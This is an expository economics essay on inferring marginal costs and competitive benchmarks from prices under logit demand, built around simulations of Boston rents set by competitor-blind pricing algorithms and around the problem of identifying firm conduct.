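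The difficulty comes from mixing groups with very different demand. If all the tenants were students with the same logit demand, profit would have a single peak, and solving the first-order condition would find it. Economists have looked for conditions that rule out a false solution. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Imperfect Competition*, gave general conditions under which equilibrium prices exist for competing firms, and further conditions under which those prices are unique. Such results require each firm's profit to have a single peak, and Conlon and Gortmaker warn that models in which households differ in their tastes may violate this requirement. For plain logit, Morrow and Skerlos proved that an equilibrium exists even when firms sell several products. Nocke and Schutz (2018) did the same for a wider family of demand models that includes logit, and gave conditions for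 uniqueness.

A result for mixed logit is more useful here. *Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand Functions* covers markets where every product has its own independent seller and each additional sale adds the same cost. It divides customers into segments and requires each seller to attract less than half of every segment, even at a high price that the paper specifies. Under that condition, an equilibrium exists, and every solution of the first-order conditions is an equilibrium. A somewhat stricter limit on each seller's share also ensures that there is only one equilibrium. The building with students and professionals violates the condition because it attracts nearly all of the professionals.

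The Boston model has 801 rentals with independent owners and constant costs, so it is the kind of market the theorem describes. Baek and colleagues impose only the first-order conditions, but with so many rentals, it seems unlikely that any one attracts half of any type of household. The observed rents are therefore probably a true equilibrium of the calibrated model. This would be easy to check directly by trying a wide range of rents for each apartment, with all other rents fixed, and seeing whether any earns more than the observed rent. Lee and Çakanyildirim (2021), in *Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand*, treat this question as essential for validating an estimated model, and look for conditions under which the fit of the first-order conditions is enough to answer it.

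### From costs back to prices

Baek and colleagues note that the first-order condition gives a unique cost for each rental, but those costs need not lead to unique rents. Going from prices to costs is easy because the slopes and shares are known at the observed prices, so for a multi-product market Conlon and Gortmaker need only invert one matrix. To go from costs to prices, we have to find prices that satisfy all the conditions at once, when the slopes and shares in those conditions also depend on the prices.

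For example, suppose two apartments with costs of 1,375 and 1,244 dollars have separate owners, and one company then buys both. At the current rents, the company's markup formula gives 714 dollars for each apartment. Adding this to the costs gives rents of 2,089 and 1,959 dollars, but at those rents more households choose the outside option, and the formula gives a markup of only about 671 dollars. Repeating the calculation gives markups of about 687 and then 681 dollars, before settling near 683. The new rents are about 2,058 and 1,927 dollars.

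This kind of repetition does not always settle on a set of prices. In simulations, Conlon and Gortmaker found that it failed between one and five percent of the time, sometimes because the prices cycled. They recommend rearranging the equations using a method from the engineering literature. In their experiments, this method reliably found an equilibrium and was about three to twelve times faster than standard alternatives. But finding one equilibrium does not show that it is the only one.

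Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes already made this distinction in their 1995 study of cars. Their estimates did not require a unique equilibrium, because they wanted to explain the prices they observed. But without a unique equilibrium, it was unclear how to use the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. The same problem could affect a Nash benchmark. If the inferred costs allowed a second equilibrium with higher rents, a pricing algorithm could raise rents above the observed level and still reach a static Nash equilibrium, so rents above the observed level would not necessarily be above every competitive level.

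### How errors in the elasticity carry over

If the elasticity is wrong, the markup is wrong by roughly the same percentage, and the cost is wrong by the same number of dollars as the markup. Suppose the rent is 2,000 dollars and the researcher overestimates the magnitude of the elasticity by 10 percent. If the true elasticity is −2, the inferred cost is 1,091 dollars instead of 1,000, about 9 percent too high. If it is −8, the inferred cost is 1,773 dollars instead of 1,750, only about 1 percent too high. High elasticities therefore make the inferred costs look robust. But the markup is about 9 percent too low in both cases, and studies of market power are usually about the markup.

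Errors in estimating how much households differ in price sensitivity can affect the inferred costs more than errors in estimating the average. In the two-apartment example, replacing the uniform price coefficient of −0.002 with the mixture changed the more expensive apartment's elasticity from −3.2 to about −1.4, which lowered its inferred cost from $1,375 to $590.

The form of the demand model also strongly affects the elasticities. In plain logit, a separate owner's markup is $1/(|\alpha|(1 - s_j))$. If the market has hundreds of apartments, each share is close to zero, and with a price coefficient of −0.002 every apartment has a markup of about 500 dollars. The inferred cost is then 2,500 dollars for an apartment that rents for 3,000 and 100 dollars for a room that rents for 600. Nearly all differences in rent become differences in inferred cost, whatever their true cause.

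*Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models* (Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixed logit frequently fails to solve this problem, although economists often assume that it does. In common versions of the model, a product's elasticity is still close to a fixed function of its own price, although the function is now curved. Two products with the same price therefore get nearly the same elasticity, and so nearly the same inferred cost, even if only one has a close rival. In the Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes data on American cars, the paper's approximation predicted the elasticities from price alone with a median error of 2.1 percent.

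The link is weaker if households that are more sensitive to price also tend to have different tastes for other features. Of the 25 recent papers that Goldszmidt and colleagues surveyed, only one estimated such a correlation freely in its main results. Seven others introduced it indirectly, by letting the same household characteristics affect both price sensitivity and other tastes. Calder-Wang and Kim's model also introduces the correlation indirectly, because its higher-income renters are less sensitive to rent and more interested in newer buildings. The Boston costs, which use their coefficients, should therefore depend less rigidly on rent than costs from a simpler model.

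Even a flexible mixed logit model may get the elasticities wrong. Goldszmidt and colleagues used an experiment in which a large American retailer randomly assigned toothpaste prices in more than four thousand stores, so they could measure how buyers responded to price without a logit model. None of their mixed logit models, including those with correlated tastes, reproduced these measurements, because buyers' responses to price differed more between similarly priced toothpastes than the models allowed.

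A researcher who has some cost data can also use the first-order condition to infer demand from costs. If we knew that the 2,000-dollar apartment had a cost of 1,688 dollars and a separate owner, we could conclude that the price coefficient was −0.004 rather than −0.002. Byrne and colleagues develop this idea into a method that needs no instruments. They look for the demand parameters at which marginal revenue, together with output and input prices, best explains the firms' reported total costs. This method would be difficult to apply to apartments because accounts leave out forgone future rent.

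## Judging algorithmic prices against the benchmark: simulated Boston rents

With a demand model and a cost for every apartment, we can compute the rents that separate owners would charge and the rents that would maximize their joint profit. Economists often describe the outcome of algorithmic pricing by its position between these two levels. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measured it with the index

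$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit that the algorithms earn, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the Nash benchmark and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the monopoly benchmark. The index is 0 if the algorithms earn what competing firms would earn, and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel.

We can also put prices into the formula, but we get a different number. In the market with buildings A and B, the Nash rent is 1,500 dollars and the joint-profit rent is 1,750. If both buildings charge 1,625 dollars, the price index is 0.5. Each building then fills 35 apartments and earns 21,875 dollars, so the profit index is 0.75. The first half of the rent increase produces three quarters of the profit gain because profit hardly changes near its maximum.

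In a laboratory study, both benchmarks can be calculated exactly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models set prices for two competing firms. The experimenters set the cost at 1, chose the demand parameters and solved the first-order condition, which gave a Nash price of about 1.473. The same parameters imply a joint-profit price of about 1.925, so a price of 1.70 would have an index of 0.5.

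The programs in Calvano and colleagues' artificial market kept prices high by temporarily punishing price cuts, then gradually returning to cooperation. Baek and colleagues study a simpler pricing rule without punishment and test it in a model of a real rental market, for which they have to infer costs.

### How ignoring competitors raises rents

Each firm starts with a record of its own past prices and sales. It fits a demand curve to the record, charges the price that would maximize profit if the curve were right, adds the new price and sales to the record, and refits the curve. The curve omits competitors' prices, perhaps because the firm cannot observe them quickly enough.

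This omission is harmless if competitors' prices move independently of the firm's own. To see what happens otherwise, let $r$ be the number of dollars by which B's rent was typically higher when A's rent was one dollar higher. With enough data, A's software estimates the slope of its demand as

$$-0.08 + 0.04\,r$$

The true slope is −0.08 when B's rent stays the same. The more the two rents have risen together, the less sensitive A's tenants appear to be. For a cost of 1,000 dollars, the table gives the rents at which both buildings would settle if $r$ stayed constant.

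| $r$ | Tenants A expects to lose by charging 100 dollars more | Rent at which both buildings settle (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,750 |

If past rents were perfectly correlated, two owners who ignored each other would charge the same as a cartel. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) derives the same two extremes for a firm with one competitor, using the example of petrol stations. The algorithm's price approaches the one that maximizes the firms' joint revenue if their past prices were perfectly correlated, and approaches the Nash price if their past prices were uncorrelated and centered on the Nash price.

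Baek and colleagues describe earlier studies of similar rules that assumed the correlation, for example by having firms experiment with prices at the same time or imitate each other. In their own simulation, firms begin by varying their prices at random, independently of each other, and the correlation appears afterwards. This exploration phase stands for whatever history a firm has when it starts using the software, such as years of setting prices by hand.

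Suppose A and B have each spent 50 months charging around 1,200 dollars, with rents that vary independently with a standard deviation of about 20 dollars. Because the variations are independent, both programs estimate the slope correctly. Each recommends 1,425 dollars, the best response to a neighbor charging 1,200. Both rents then rise by 225 dollars in the same month, and A loses only nine tenants, whereas it would have lost 18 if B had stayed at 1,200. This month strongly influences the fitted line because its rent is so far from the others, and $r$ jumps from 0 to 0.71. The next recommendations are 1,605, 1,698 and 1,723 dollars, well above the Nash rent of 1,500.

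Rents that fall together have a similar effect. If both buildings had tried rents around 1,600 dollars, the programs would first recommend 1,525, then 1,552 and 1,561. The owners would start to compete, but their simultaneous cuts would make tenants look less sensitive to rent, so the programs would partly reverse them.

More independent variation during exploration reduces the bias because it helps each program estimate the true slope more accurately. If the rents around 1,200 dollars had varied by 100 dollars instead of 20, the second recommendation would have been 1,441 dollars rather than 1,605.

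The bias can also go the other way. If A had explored around 1,300 dollars and B around 1,700, A would raise its rent to 1,550 and B would cut its rent to 1,450. The rents would then be negatively correlated, so both programs would overestimate tenants' sensitivity. They would next recommend about 1,440 and 1,423 dollars, both below the Nash rent.

Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above Nash if every firm explores above its best response to the others' average prices, or if every firm explores below it. All firms then start by moving their prices in the same direction, and the proof shows that they keep doing so, which keeps the correlation positive. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting prices meet this condition.

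The paper also calculates the final prices when all firms explore around the same price, their variations are very small and the software runs for a very long time. If the starting price is between the Nash and monopoly benchmarks, prices stay where they started. Otherwise, they move to the monopoly benchmark, or to the highest price the model allows if that is lower. A and B would end up at 1,750 dollars after exploring around 1,200, but at 1,600 after exploring around 1,600. The lower starting rent leads to the higher final rent because the owners then have more room to raise rents together.

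These results are for identical firms with linear demand. In the paper's calculations for ten such firms, with starting prices drawn from a common range, the average final price was above the Nash price for 78.6 percent of the ranges tried. On the price index, where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the averages ran from about −0.04 to 1, so the averages below the Nash price were only slightly below it.

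### The Boston market

For a more realistic test, Baek and colleagues used census survey data on rentals in the core of Boston. They dropped households with incomes below $30,000 and the cheapest five percent of rentals for each number of bedrooms. This left 920 households and 801 rentals, each rental modeled as an independent firm. The price and taste coefficients come from Calder-Wang and Kim.

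The observed rents are the Nash benchmark by construction. The quartiles of shadow cost divided by observed rent are 0.817 and 0.877. The researchers calculated the monopoly benchmark by maximizing the joint profit of all 801 rentals, and the quartiles of monopoly rent divided by observed rent are 1.236 and 1.263. For example, an apartment that rents for 2,000 dollars might have a shadow cost of 1,700 dollars and a monopoly rent of 2,500 dollars, so its markup would rise from 300 to 800 dollars under monopoly pricing.

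The pricing rule is the same as before, except that each landlord fits a logit curve instead of a straight line. It relates the rental's share to its own rent:

$$\ln\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} \approx \eta_j + \theta_j\,p_j$$

The landlord then chooses the rent that maximizes predicted share times the markup over shadow cost. The simulated landlords therefore know the costs the researchers inferred and misunderstand only demand.

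The first experiment has 50 periods of exploration and 450 periods in which landlords follow the rule. It varies three features of the exploration phase:

- The average exploration rent runs from 80 to 130 percent of the observed rent, in steps of two percentage points.
- The dispersion across rentals is 2 or 10 percent. It determines how much the exploration level, relative to the observed rent, differs from one rental to another.
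- The noise within each rental is also 2 or 10 percent. It determines how much a landlord varies the rent from one period to the next.

This makes 104 combinations. In one, the researchers draw a rent at random between about $1,545 and $1,655, and the landlord of a $2,000 apartment tries rents around it, varying them by about $32 from period to period.

### Where the simulated rents ended up

The median rental finished above its Nash rent over most of the grid. Even the 10th percentile was above Nash, except when landlords explored close to the observed rents. When exploration levels differed little across rentals, the results followed the theory closely. Final rents were near Nash when landlords explored near Nash, and rose toward the monopoly benchmark as exploration moved away from Nash in either direction. They rose more steeply when landlords explored below Nash than above it.

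Greater dispersion across rentals weakened this pattern, although final rents still exceeded the Nash level over a broad range. More noise within each rental brought final rents closer to the Nash level, especially if exploration had started above it. If exploration had started below it, the landlords raised rents together, which produced enough correlated variation to outweigh much of the noise.

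Baek and colleagues report these results as percentage changes from the observed rents. We can convert them to the price index by dividing by the distance to the monopoly benchmark, which is about 25 percent for a typical rental, so a final rent 10 percent above the observed one has an index of about 0.4.

The second experiment measured how long the increase takes. It set both kinds of variation at 5 percent, started exploration at 80 or 120 percent of the observed rents, and continued it for 10 or 50 periods. After five periods of following the rule, the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile were all above Nash in all four cases. Most of the increase had happened by period 50. Fifty periods is about a year if landlords reprice every week, but more than four years if they reprice every month. The increase was quickest after a short exploration below Nash, partly because a short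 record gives each new rent more influence on the fitted curve.

Other pricing rules can lead to different results. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) proves that one class of algorithms, which favor the prices that have earned the most on average, converges to Nash prices in several standard models. In its experiments with other algorithms, lasting supracompetitive prices were an exception, appearing when a few sellers all used Q-learning, the method in Calvano and colleagues' study, or all used UCB, which is designed to try prices whose profitability is still uncertain. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly converged to Nash.

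Having the Boston landlords keep experimenting with prices might also change the result. Baek and colleagues discuss two 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and coauthors, in which firms fit the same kind of incomplete demand curve but keep making small random price changes every period. If those changes are independent and nothing else links the firms' prices, the prices converge to Nash. The Boston landlords stop experimenting after the exploration phase, so they never collect the evidence that would correct their estimates.

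They also accept every recommendation. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that managers using RealPage's software accept 80 to 90 percent of recommended rents. The remaining cases could be important. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, for example, an analyst who sees a competitor charging less than the algorithm recommends lowers the price to match.

RealPage's software also has more information than the simulated landlords. According to the company, it uses anonymized rent data from many sources to estimate how demand responds to price. Calder-Wang and Kim list demand models that ignore competitors among the possible causes of high rents, but they could not check this because they had no access to the algorithms. The simulation therefore shows what one plausible kind of software could do, but it does not reconstruct a product that landlords use.

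### Simulated rents and actual rents

The simulation is evidence that landlords who followed this rule, in a market with these demand and cost parameters, would usually charge more than the Nash rents. As in a laboratory study, the researchers fixed the costs before the landlords began pricing, so they know the exact benchmark for the market they built.

The simulation assumes that actual Boston rents are competitive, so it cannot test whether they are. Baek and colleagues say that they chose the shadow costs to rationalize the observed rents as a Nash equilibrium, so the index for those rents would have been zero whatever the rents were. Suppose buildings A and B each had a true cost of 1,000 dollars and their owners had secretly agreed to charge 1,750. The same calibration would give each building a cost of 1,375 dollars and classify the cartel's rent as the Nash benchmark.

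If some Boston landlords were already using pricing software when the census survey recorded their rents, the benchmark includes any effect the software had on those rents. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that by 2019, landlords used such software for 34 percent of the apartments in their database, which covers professionally managed buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. In their ten-city sample, a model in which users of the same software maximize their joint profit fits the data better than one in which they price independently.

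We can use A and B to see how much a wrong cost would matter. Suppose both buildings currently charge 1,500 dollars and their owners adopt the pricing rule after exploring rents near that level. The table gives the long-run result for three possible true costs, again assuming that rents vary very little during exploration.

| True cost (dollars) | Nash rent | Monopoly rent | Price index of the current rent | Long-run rent under the rule |
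| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 1,433 | 1,700 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 1,100 | 1,567 | 1,800 | −0.29 | 1,800 |

A researcher who assumes a cost of 1,000 dollars predicts that the software will leave the rent at 1,500. If the true cost is 900 dollars, that prediction is right, but the researcher will think the rent is competitive, although it is a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If the true cost is 1,100 dollars, the prediction is wrong. The current rent is then below the Nash level, so both owners start by raising it, and under the rule it ends up at 1,800.

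Even the middle row is less safe than it looks. In a simulation with two firms and random demand, Baek and colleagues started exploration at 0.66, just below a Nash price of 0.667. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest moved close to the monopoly price.

Actual rents could well be below the static Nash level. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that between 2012 and 2019, landlords without pricing software charged markups too low to maximize their own profits. Rents were rising in those years, and these landlords may have been slow to adjust.

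The direction of the Boston result should be the same if costs were different, because the bias comes from leaving competitors' rents out of the demand estimate, which happens whatever the landlords' costs are. If we repeated the simulation with different costs and recalculated the Nash rents, we would still expect landlords who explored well below or well above those rents to finish above them. We would also still expect more noise to reduce the effect. But the exploration level that produces the lowest index would no longer be the observed rent, and the dollar increases and the distance to the monopoly benchmark would change.

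### Elasticities higher than in the source study

One way to judge whether the inferred costs are realistic is to check the elasticities they imply. At the quartiles of the Boston costs, these are −1/0.183 and −1/0.123, or about −5.5 and −8.1.

These figures are much larger in magnitude than Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of −3.26 for individual buildings. (The text of their 2026 version describes −3.26 as the median, but the table lists it as the mean and gives a median of −3.00.) At an elasticity of −3.26, the shadow cost would be 69 percent of the rent. For a 2,000-dollar apartment, the cost would be about 1,390 dollars instead of 1,700, and the markup would be twice as large.

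Part of the explanation is that Baek and colleagues' Boston simulation uses coefficients from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA, 2024) quotes the 2024 version's median elasticity for individual buildings as −4.79, so Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate fell by about a third between the two versions.

Differences in rent could account for much of the rest, since the elasticity is roughly the price coefficient times the rent. The average rent in Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 sample is $1,431. If it was similar in the 2024 sample, an elasticity of −4.79 corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.0033 per dollar. With that coefficient, rents between about $1,630 and $2,430 would produce the elasticities in the Boston simulation. With the 2026 estimate, rents would need to be between about $2,400 and $3,570. These ranges are rough, partly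 because expensive apartments attract richer tenants, who are less sensitive to rent.

Inflation may have contributed. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated their coefficients from rents up to 2019. If the Boston rents are more recent and were not adjusted for inflation, a general rise in prices makes tenants appear more sensitive to rent in the model.

The two studies also define a product differently. A building usually contains several types of apartment, and a tenant who leaves one type may take another in the same building, so demand for a building is less elastic than demand for a single rental. This difference can explain only a small part of the gap. In the 2026 version, 79 percent of the tenants who leave an apartment in the database choose a rental outside the database. Even if all the rest stayed in the same building, the elasticity for a single type would be only about −4.1. Excluding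 low-income households from the Boston data works in the opposite direction, because poorer renters are more sensitive to rent.

Demand for expensive apartments may really be more elastic, so the gap does not prove that the Boston elasticities are wrong, but it does affect the size of the results. As a rough check, suppose the 801 rentals are identical in a plain logit model and have typical Boston values, with a shadow cost of 85 percent of the rent and a monopoly rent 25 percent above the observed one. Then about 10 percent of households choose the outside option at the observed rents, and about 38 percent at the monopoly rents. If we keep the 10 percent share but change the elasticity to −3.26, the monopoly rent is about 50 percent above the observed rent. Landlords who explored at 120 percent of the observed rent would then have started 40 percent of the way from the observed rent to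 the monopoly benchmark, rather than the 80 percent implied by the Boston values.

The calculated outside share is also a reason for caution, because the landlords would lose almost a third of their tenants at the monopoly benchmark. Whether a real cartel would find that profitable depends on where those tenants could go, which is hard to infer from rents and shares at a single date.

A researcher could avoid borrowing coefficients by estimating demand in the market where the algorithms will compete, but would still need the sellers' costs to calculate a Nash benchmark.

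## Why one set of prices cannot reveal both costs and conduct

We need an assumption about conduct to infer costs from prices, and we cannot test that assumption with prices and market shares from a single date. For a given demand model, each assumption about conduct implies its own markups and therefore its own costs, and all of these sets of costs fit the data perfectly.

Conduct enters the cost formula, $\lambda = p - \Delta^{-1}s$, only through the ownership matrix, which sets the weights on the demand slopes in $\Delta$. Any weights that leave $\Delta$ invertible give costs at which the observed prices satisfy the first-order conditions, so those conditions cannot also determine the weights. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024) note that an ideal test would compare the markups a model implies with the true ones, but researchers rarely observe true markups.

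### One price, four explanations

The standard laboratory market for pricing algorithms, which Calvano and colleagues used in 2020, has two firms and logit demand. Firm 1's share is

$$s_1 = \frac{\exp\big((2-p_1)/0.25\big)}{1 + \exp\big((2-p_1)/0.25\big) + \exp\big((2-p_2)/0.25\big)}$$

and firm 2's share has the same form. The number 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 is the scale of buyers' random tastes. A smaller scale would make buyers more sensitive to price. As in the experiment with language models, each unit costs 1 to supply, the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

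Suppose the two firms collude and charge 1.925, which gives each a share of 0.365. An analyst knows the demand model and sees the prices and shares, but does not know the cost. If each firm gives the other's profit a weight of $\kappa$ relative to its own, the first-order condition implies a markup of

$$\frac{0.25}{1-(1+\kappa)\,s}$$

where $s$ is the share of one firm. The table shows what the analyst would infer under four assumptions. Its last column gives the pass-through, which here is the increase in price per unit of cost when both firms' costs rise by the same small amount.

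| Assumed conduct | Inferred markup | Inferred cost | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price equal to marginal cost | 0 | 1.925 | 1.00 |
| Nash ($\kappa = 0$) | 0.394 | 1.531 | 0.80 |
| Partial coordination ($\kappa = 0.5$) | 0.552 | 1.373 | 0.58 |
| Joint profit maximization ($\kappa = 1$) | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.27 |

Only the last row is true, but an analyst who assumes Nash will find nothing wrong. The inferred cost of 1.531 is positive and about 80 percent of the price, and the elasticity of −4.9 is unremarkable. The analyst concludes that the price of 1.925 is competitive and that a monopolist with that inferred cost would charge about 2.107. The analyst therefore places the firms at 0 on the price index, when their true value is 1.

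As with the Boston rents, the index would be 0 whatever the two firms charged. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026), pricing programs in the same market learned to charge 1.646 on average, about 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Each program generally followed its rival's price cuts and increases, which discourages undercutting. An outsider who saw both firms charging 1.646 and assumed a Nash equilibrium would infer a cost of 1.195 instead of the true 1, and the programs would appear to be competing.

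The analyst therefore cannot test the observed prices against a benchmark set equal to them. If the analyst uses that benchmark to judge other prices, the mistake carries over. For example, if the cartel later broke up and the price fell to the true Nash level of 1.473, the analyst would see firms charging less than their inferred cost of 1.531 and might suspect them of trying to drive each other out of business.

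### Changes that would expose the error

All four explanations fit the price of 1.925, but they imply different outcomes when conditions change. The next table compares the analyst's model (Nash pricing with a cost of 1.531) with the truth (joint profit maximization with a cost of 1).

| Change | Firm 1's new price in the analyst's model | Firm 1's actual new price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms' costs rise by 0.1 | 2.005 | 1.953 |
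| Only firm 2's cost rises by 0.1 | 1.939 | 1.892 |
| The quality of both products rises from 2 to 2.1 | 1.944 | 1.999 |
| One firm buys the other | 2.107 | 1.925 |

If each unit sold is taxed by 0.1, an analyst assuming a Nash equilibrium expects the firms to pass on 80 percent of the tax, but a cartel passes on less than 30 percent. In this model, the cartel's markup is 0.25 divided by the outside share. A higher price sends more buyers to the outside option, so the best markup falls and offsets most of the tax. A firm acting alone has a markup of 0.25 divided by one minus its own share, which changes much less as prices rise.

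If the analyst repeats the inference after the tax, the inferred cost rises by only 0.035, although the tax alone should have added 0.1. The analyst could keep the Nash assumption by supposing that some other cost fell by 0.065 at the same time. That could happen once, but if the analyst had to suppose it after every tax change, we would have good reason to doubt the assumption. Tax changes can therefore serve as an instrument for testing the assumption, provided they are unrelated to changes in the firms' other costs.

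When only firm 2's cost rises, the two models predict opposite changes in firm 1's price. A competing firm 1 would raise its price because its rival has become more expensive, while a cartel would lower firm 1's price to keep some of the buyers who leave firm 2. A merger would not change the cartel's prices, because the firms already set them jointly.

Economists have used pass-through to study conduct since at least 1981, when Daniel Sumner proposed comparing prices with unit taxes. But Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Firm Conduct*, explain that a simple regression of prices on taxes is valid only for a narrow class of models. In most models, pass-through is a table of numbers showing how each product's cost affects each product's price, and these numbers change with market conditions.

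Pass-through also depends on the curvature of demand, meaning how buyers' sensitivity changes as the price rises. In the linear market with buildings A and B, pass-through is 0.67 under Nash pricing and 0.50 under joint profit maximization. In the logit duopoly, it is 0.80 and 0.27. An observed pass-through of 0.50 would therefore imply full collusion under the linear model, but under the logit model it would imply that each firm gives its rival's profit a weight of about 0.64.

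*Pass through Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets* illustrates this problem with real traders, who passed on only 22 percent of a reduction in their costs. Under the simplest form of perfect competition, they would have passed on all of it. Either perfect collusion with moderately concave demand or a weaker form of competition with highly concave demand could explain the result, so the study included a second experiment to measure the curvature of demand.

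### When marginal cost depends on output

The pass-through comparison also assumes that a firm's marginal cost stays the same however much it sells. If the analyst lets marginal cost vary with output, a wrong assumption about conduct can still fit the data after both a tax and an increase in demand.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, explained why one set of prices cannot reveal both costs and conduct, and what kind of change would make it possible to infer both. His model has one homogeneous good and linear curves. For example, suppose $Q$ identical apartments rent for $P = 2{,}500 - 10Q$ dollars each, and we observe 100 apartments rented at 1,500 dollars. Competitive landlords take the market rent as given, so rent equals marginal cost, and they would rent out 100 apartments at 1,500 dollars if their marginal cost were $15Q$. A cartel sets marginal revenue,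 $2{,}500 - 20Q$, equal to marginal cost, so it would choose the same quantity and rent if its marginal cost were $5Q$.

| Change | New demand | Competition, marginal cost $15Q$ | Cartel, marginal cost $5Q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2{,}500 - 10Q$ | 100 apartments at $1,500 | 100 apartments at $1,500 |
| Demand rises by the same amount at every quantity | $3{,}000 - 10Q$ | 120 at $1,800 | 120 at $1,800 |
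| Tax of $250 per apartment | $2{,}500 - 10Q$ | 90 at $1,600 | 90 at $1,600 |
| Demand rotates around the observed point | $2{,}000 - 5Q$ | 100 at $1,500 | 133 at $1,333 |

Only the rotation separates the two explanations. Tenants become more sensitive to rent, but at 1,500 dollars they still want 100 apartments. Competitive landlords keep charging 1,500 dollars, since demand still meets their cost curve at the same point. The cartel lowers the rent, because a cut now brings in more tenants than it would have before. Bresnahan suggests that a change in the price of a substitute good could rotate demand in this way.

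A change in the slope of demand alone cannot distinguish competition from a cartel. If demand changed from $2{,}500 - 10Q$ to $2{,}500 - 5Q$, competitive landlords would let 125 apartments at 1,875 dollars. A cartel with a marginal cost of $30Q - 2{,}500$, which also fits the original observation, would do the same. But this cartel cannot explain the parallel increase in demand, which requires a marginal cost of $5Q$, or 600 dollars at 120 apartments instead of 1,100. If the intercept and the slope both change, no single cost curve can make the cartel explanation fit.

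Lawrence Lau published a companion paper in 1982 that aimed to extend the result to demand curves of any shape. According to his theorem, researchers cannot separate cost from conduct if all the variables that shift demand work through one combined index, apart from one special case. Economists relied on this condition for decades, but Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, show that it is wrong. A single index is sufficient if it changes both the slope and the intercept. They prove that identification fails only if demand has the form

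$$P = Q^{a}\,r(X) + s(Q)$$

where $X$ stands for the demand shifters, $r$ and $s$ are functions, and $a$ is a constant. (One value of $a$, which depends on the true conduct, is an exception.) With $a = 0$, the shifters move only the intercept, as in the parallel increase above. With $a = 1$, they change only the slope. The theorem takes the demand curve as known and leaves out random shocks, so in practice researchers need more data than it suggests.

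Genesove and Mullin found a suitable change in demand in the sugar industry, where demand rose during the summer canning season, and used it to estimate conduct. Like Bresnahan, they summarize conduct in one number that runs from 0 for perfect competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. They warn that an industry alternating between the two extremes could average 0.5 without ever behaving in an intermediate way. Kenneth Corts raised a broader objection in 1999. If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, a static model like this can underestimate how much firms collude, even if they achieve the full monopoly outcome.

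### Markets with many products

When products differ, a single number cannot describe conduct, because each firm could give a different weight to each competitor's profit. In *Identification of the oligopoly solution concept in a differentiated-products industry*, Nevo (1998) found that the requirements for estimating these weights are hard to satisfy in practice, and discussed a "menu" approach instead. The researcher specifies a few models, such as Nash pricing and full collusion, and compares how well they fit. Nevo used this approach for the cereal brands.

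Berry and Haile (2014), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data*, gave the first general version of Bresnahan's argument for distinguishing models of oligopoly. Their condition requires variables that affect markups but are unrelated to the unobserved part of a product's own cost. If the assumed model is correct, the part of the inferred cost not explained by output and measured cost factors should not vary systematically with these variables. Dearing and colleagues list competitors' costs and the characteristics of a firm's own and competing products as typical examples. Entry and exit can also help because they change which close substitutes a product faces.

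The logit duopoly shows why changes in a competitor's costs are useful. When the quality of both products rises, the analyst infers a cost of 1.599 from the cartel's new price, up from 1.531. Each firm's share has grown from 0.365 to 0.375, so the analyst can say that marginal cost rises with output. But when only firm 2's cost rises, firm 1's share grows to 0.431 and its inferred cost falls to 1.453, so marginal cost would have to fall with output. No cost curve for firm 1 fits all three observations, so the analyst has to give up either the Nash assumption or the demand model.

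Without such variables, even rich data on prices and quantities can be ambiguous. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with pricing software charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software. If the software only helped landlords respond faster to market conditions, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Coordination would explain why they did not, but so would higher marginal costs in those neighborhoods. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore went on to run a formal test with instruments.

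The Boston data, a single snapshot, contain no tax change, rotation of demand or new competitor that could contradict the Nash assumption.

### Airline costs under three assumptions

In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto and Williams measured how much the assumption matters for U.S. airlines. Their data cover 6,366 routes from 2006 to 2008, with an average one-way fare of about $223. They estimated demand and costs three times: once assuming Nash pricing, once assuming that all airlines on a route maximize their joint profit, and once also estimating how much weight each airline gives to another's profit.

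In the third version, the weight depends on the number of routes both airlines serve. The idea is that airlines that meet on many routes have more to lose from a price war, because a price cut on one route can bring retaliation on all the others. The instruments are the shares of airport gates each airline leases. Most gate leases run for many years, so an airline cannot easily adjust its shares when its costs or demand change.

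The estimated median marginal cost was $106.20 per passenger assuming Nash pricing, $61.30 assuming full cooperation and $74.60 in the flexible model. The Nash estimate was therefore about 40 percent higher than the flexible model's. Connecting service seemed more expensive to provide than nonstop service under Nash pricing, but cheaper under full cooperation.

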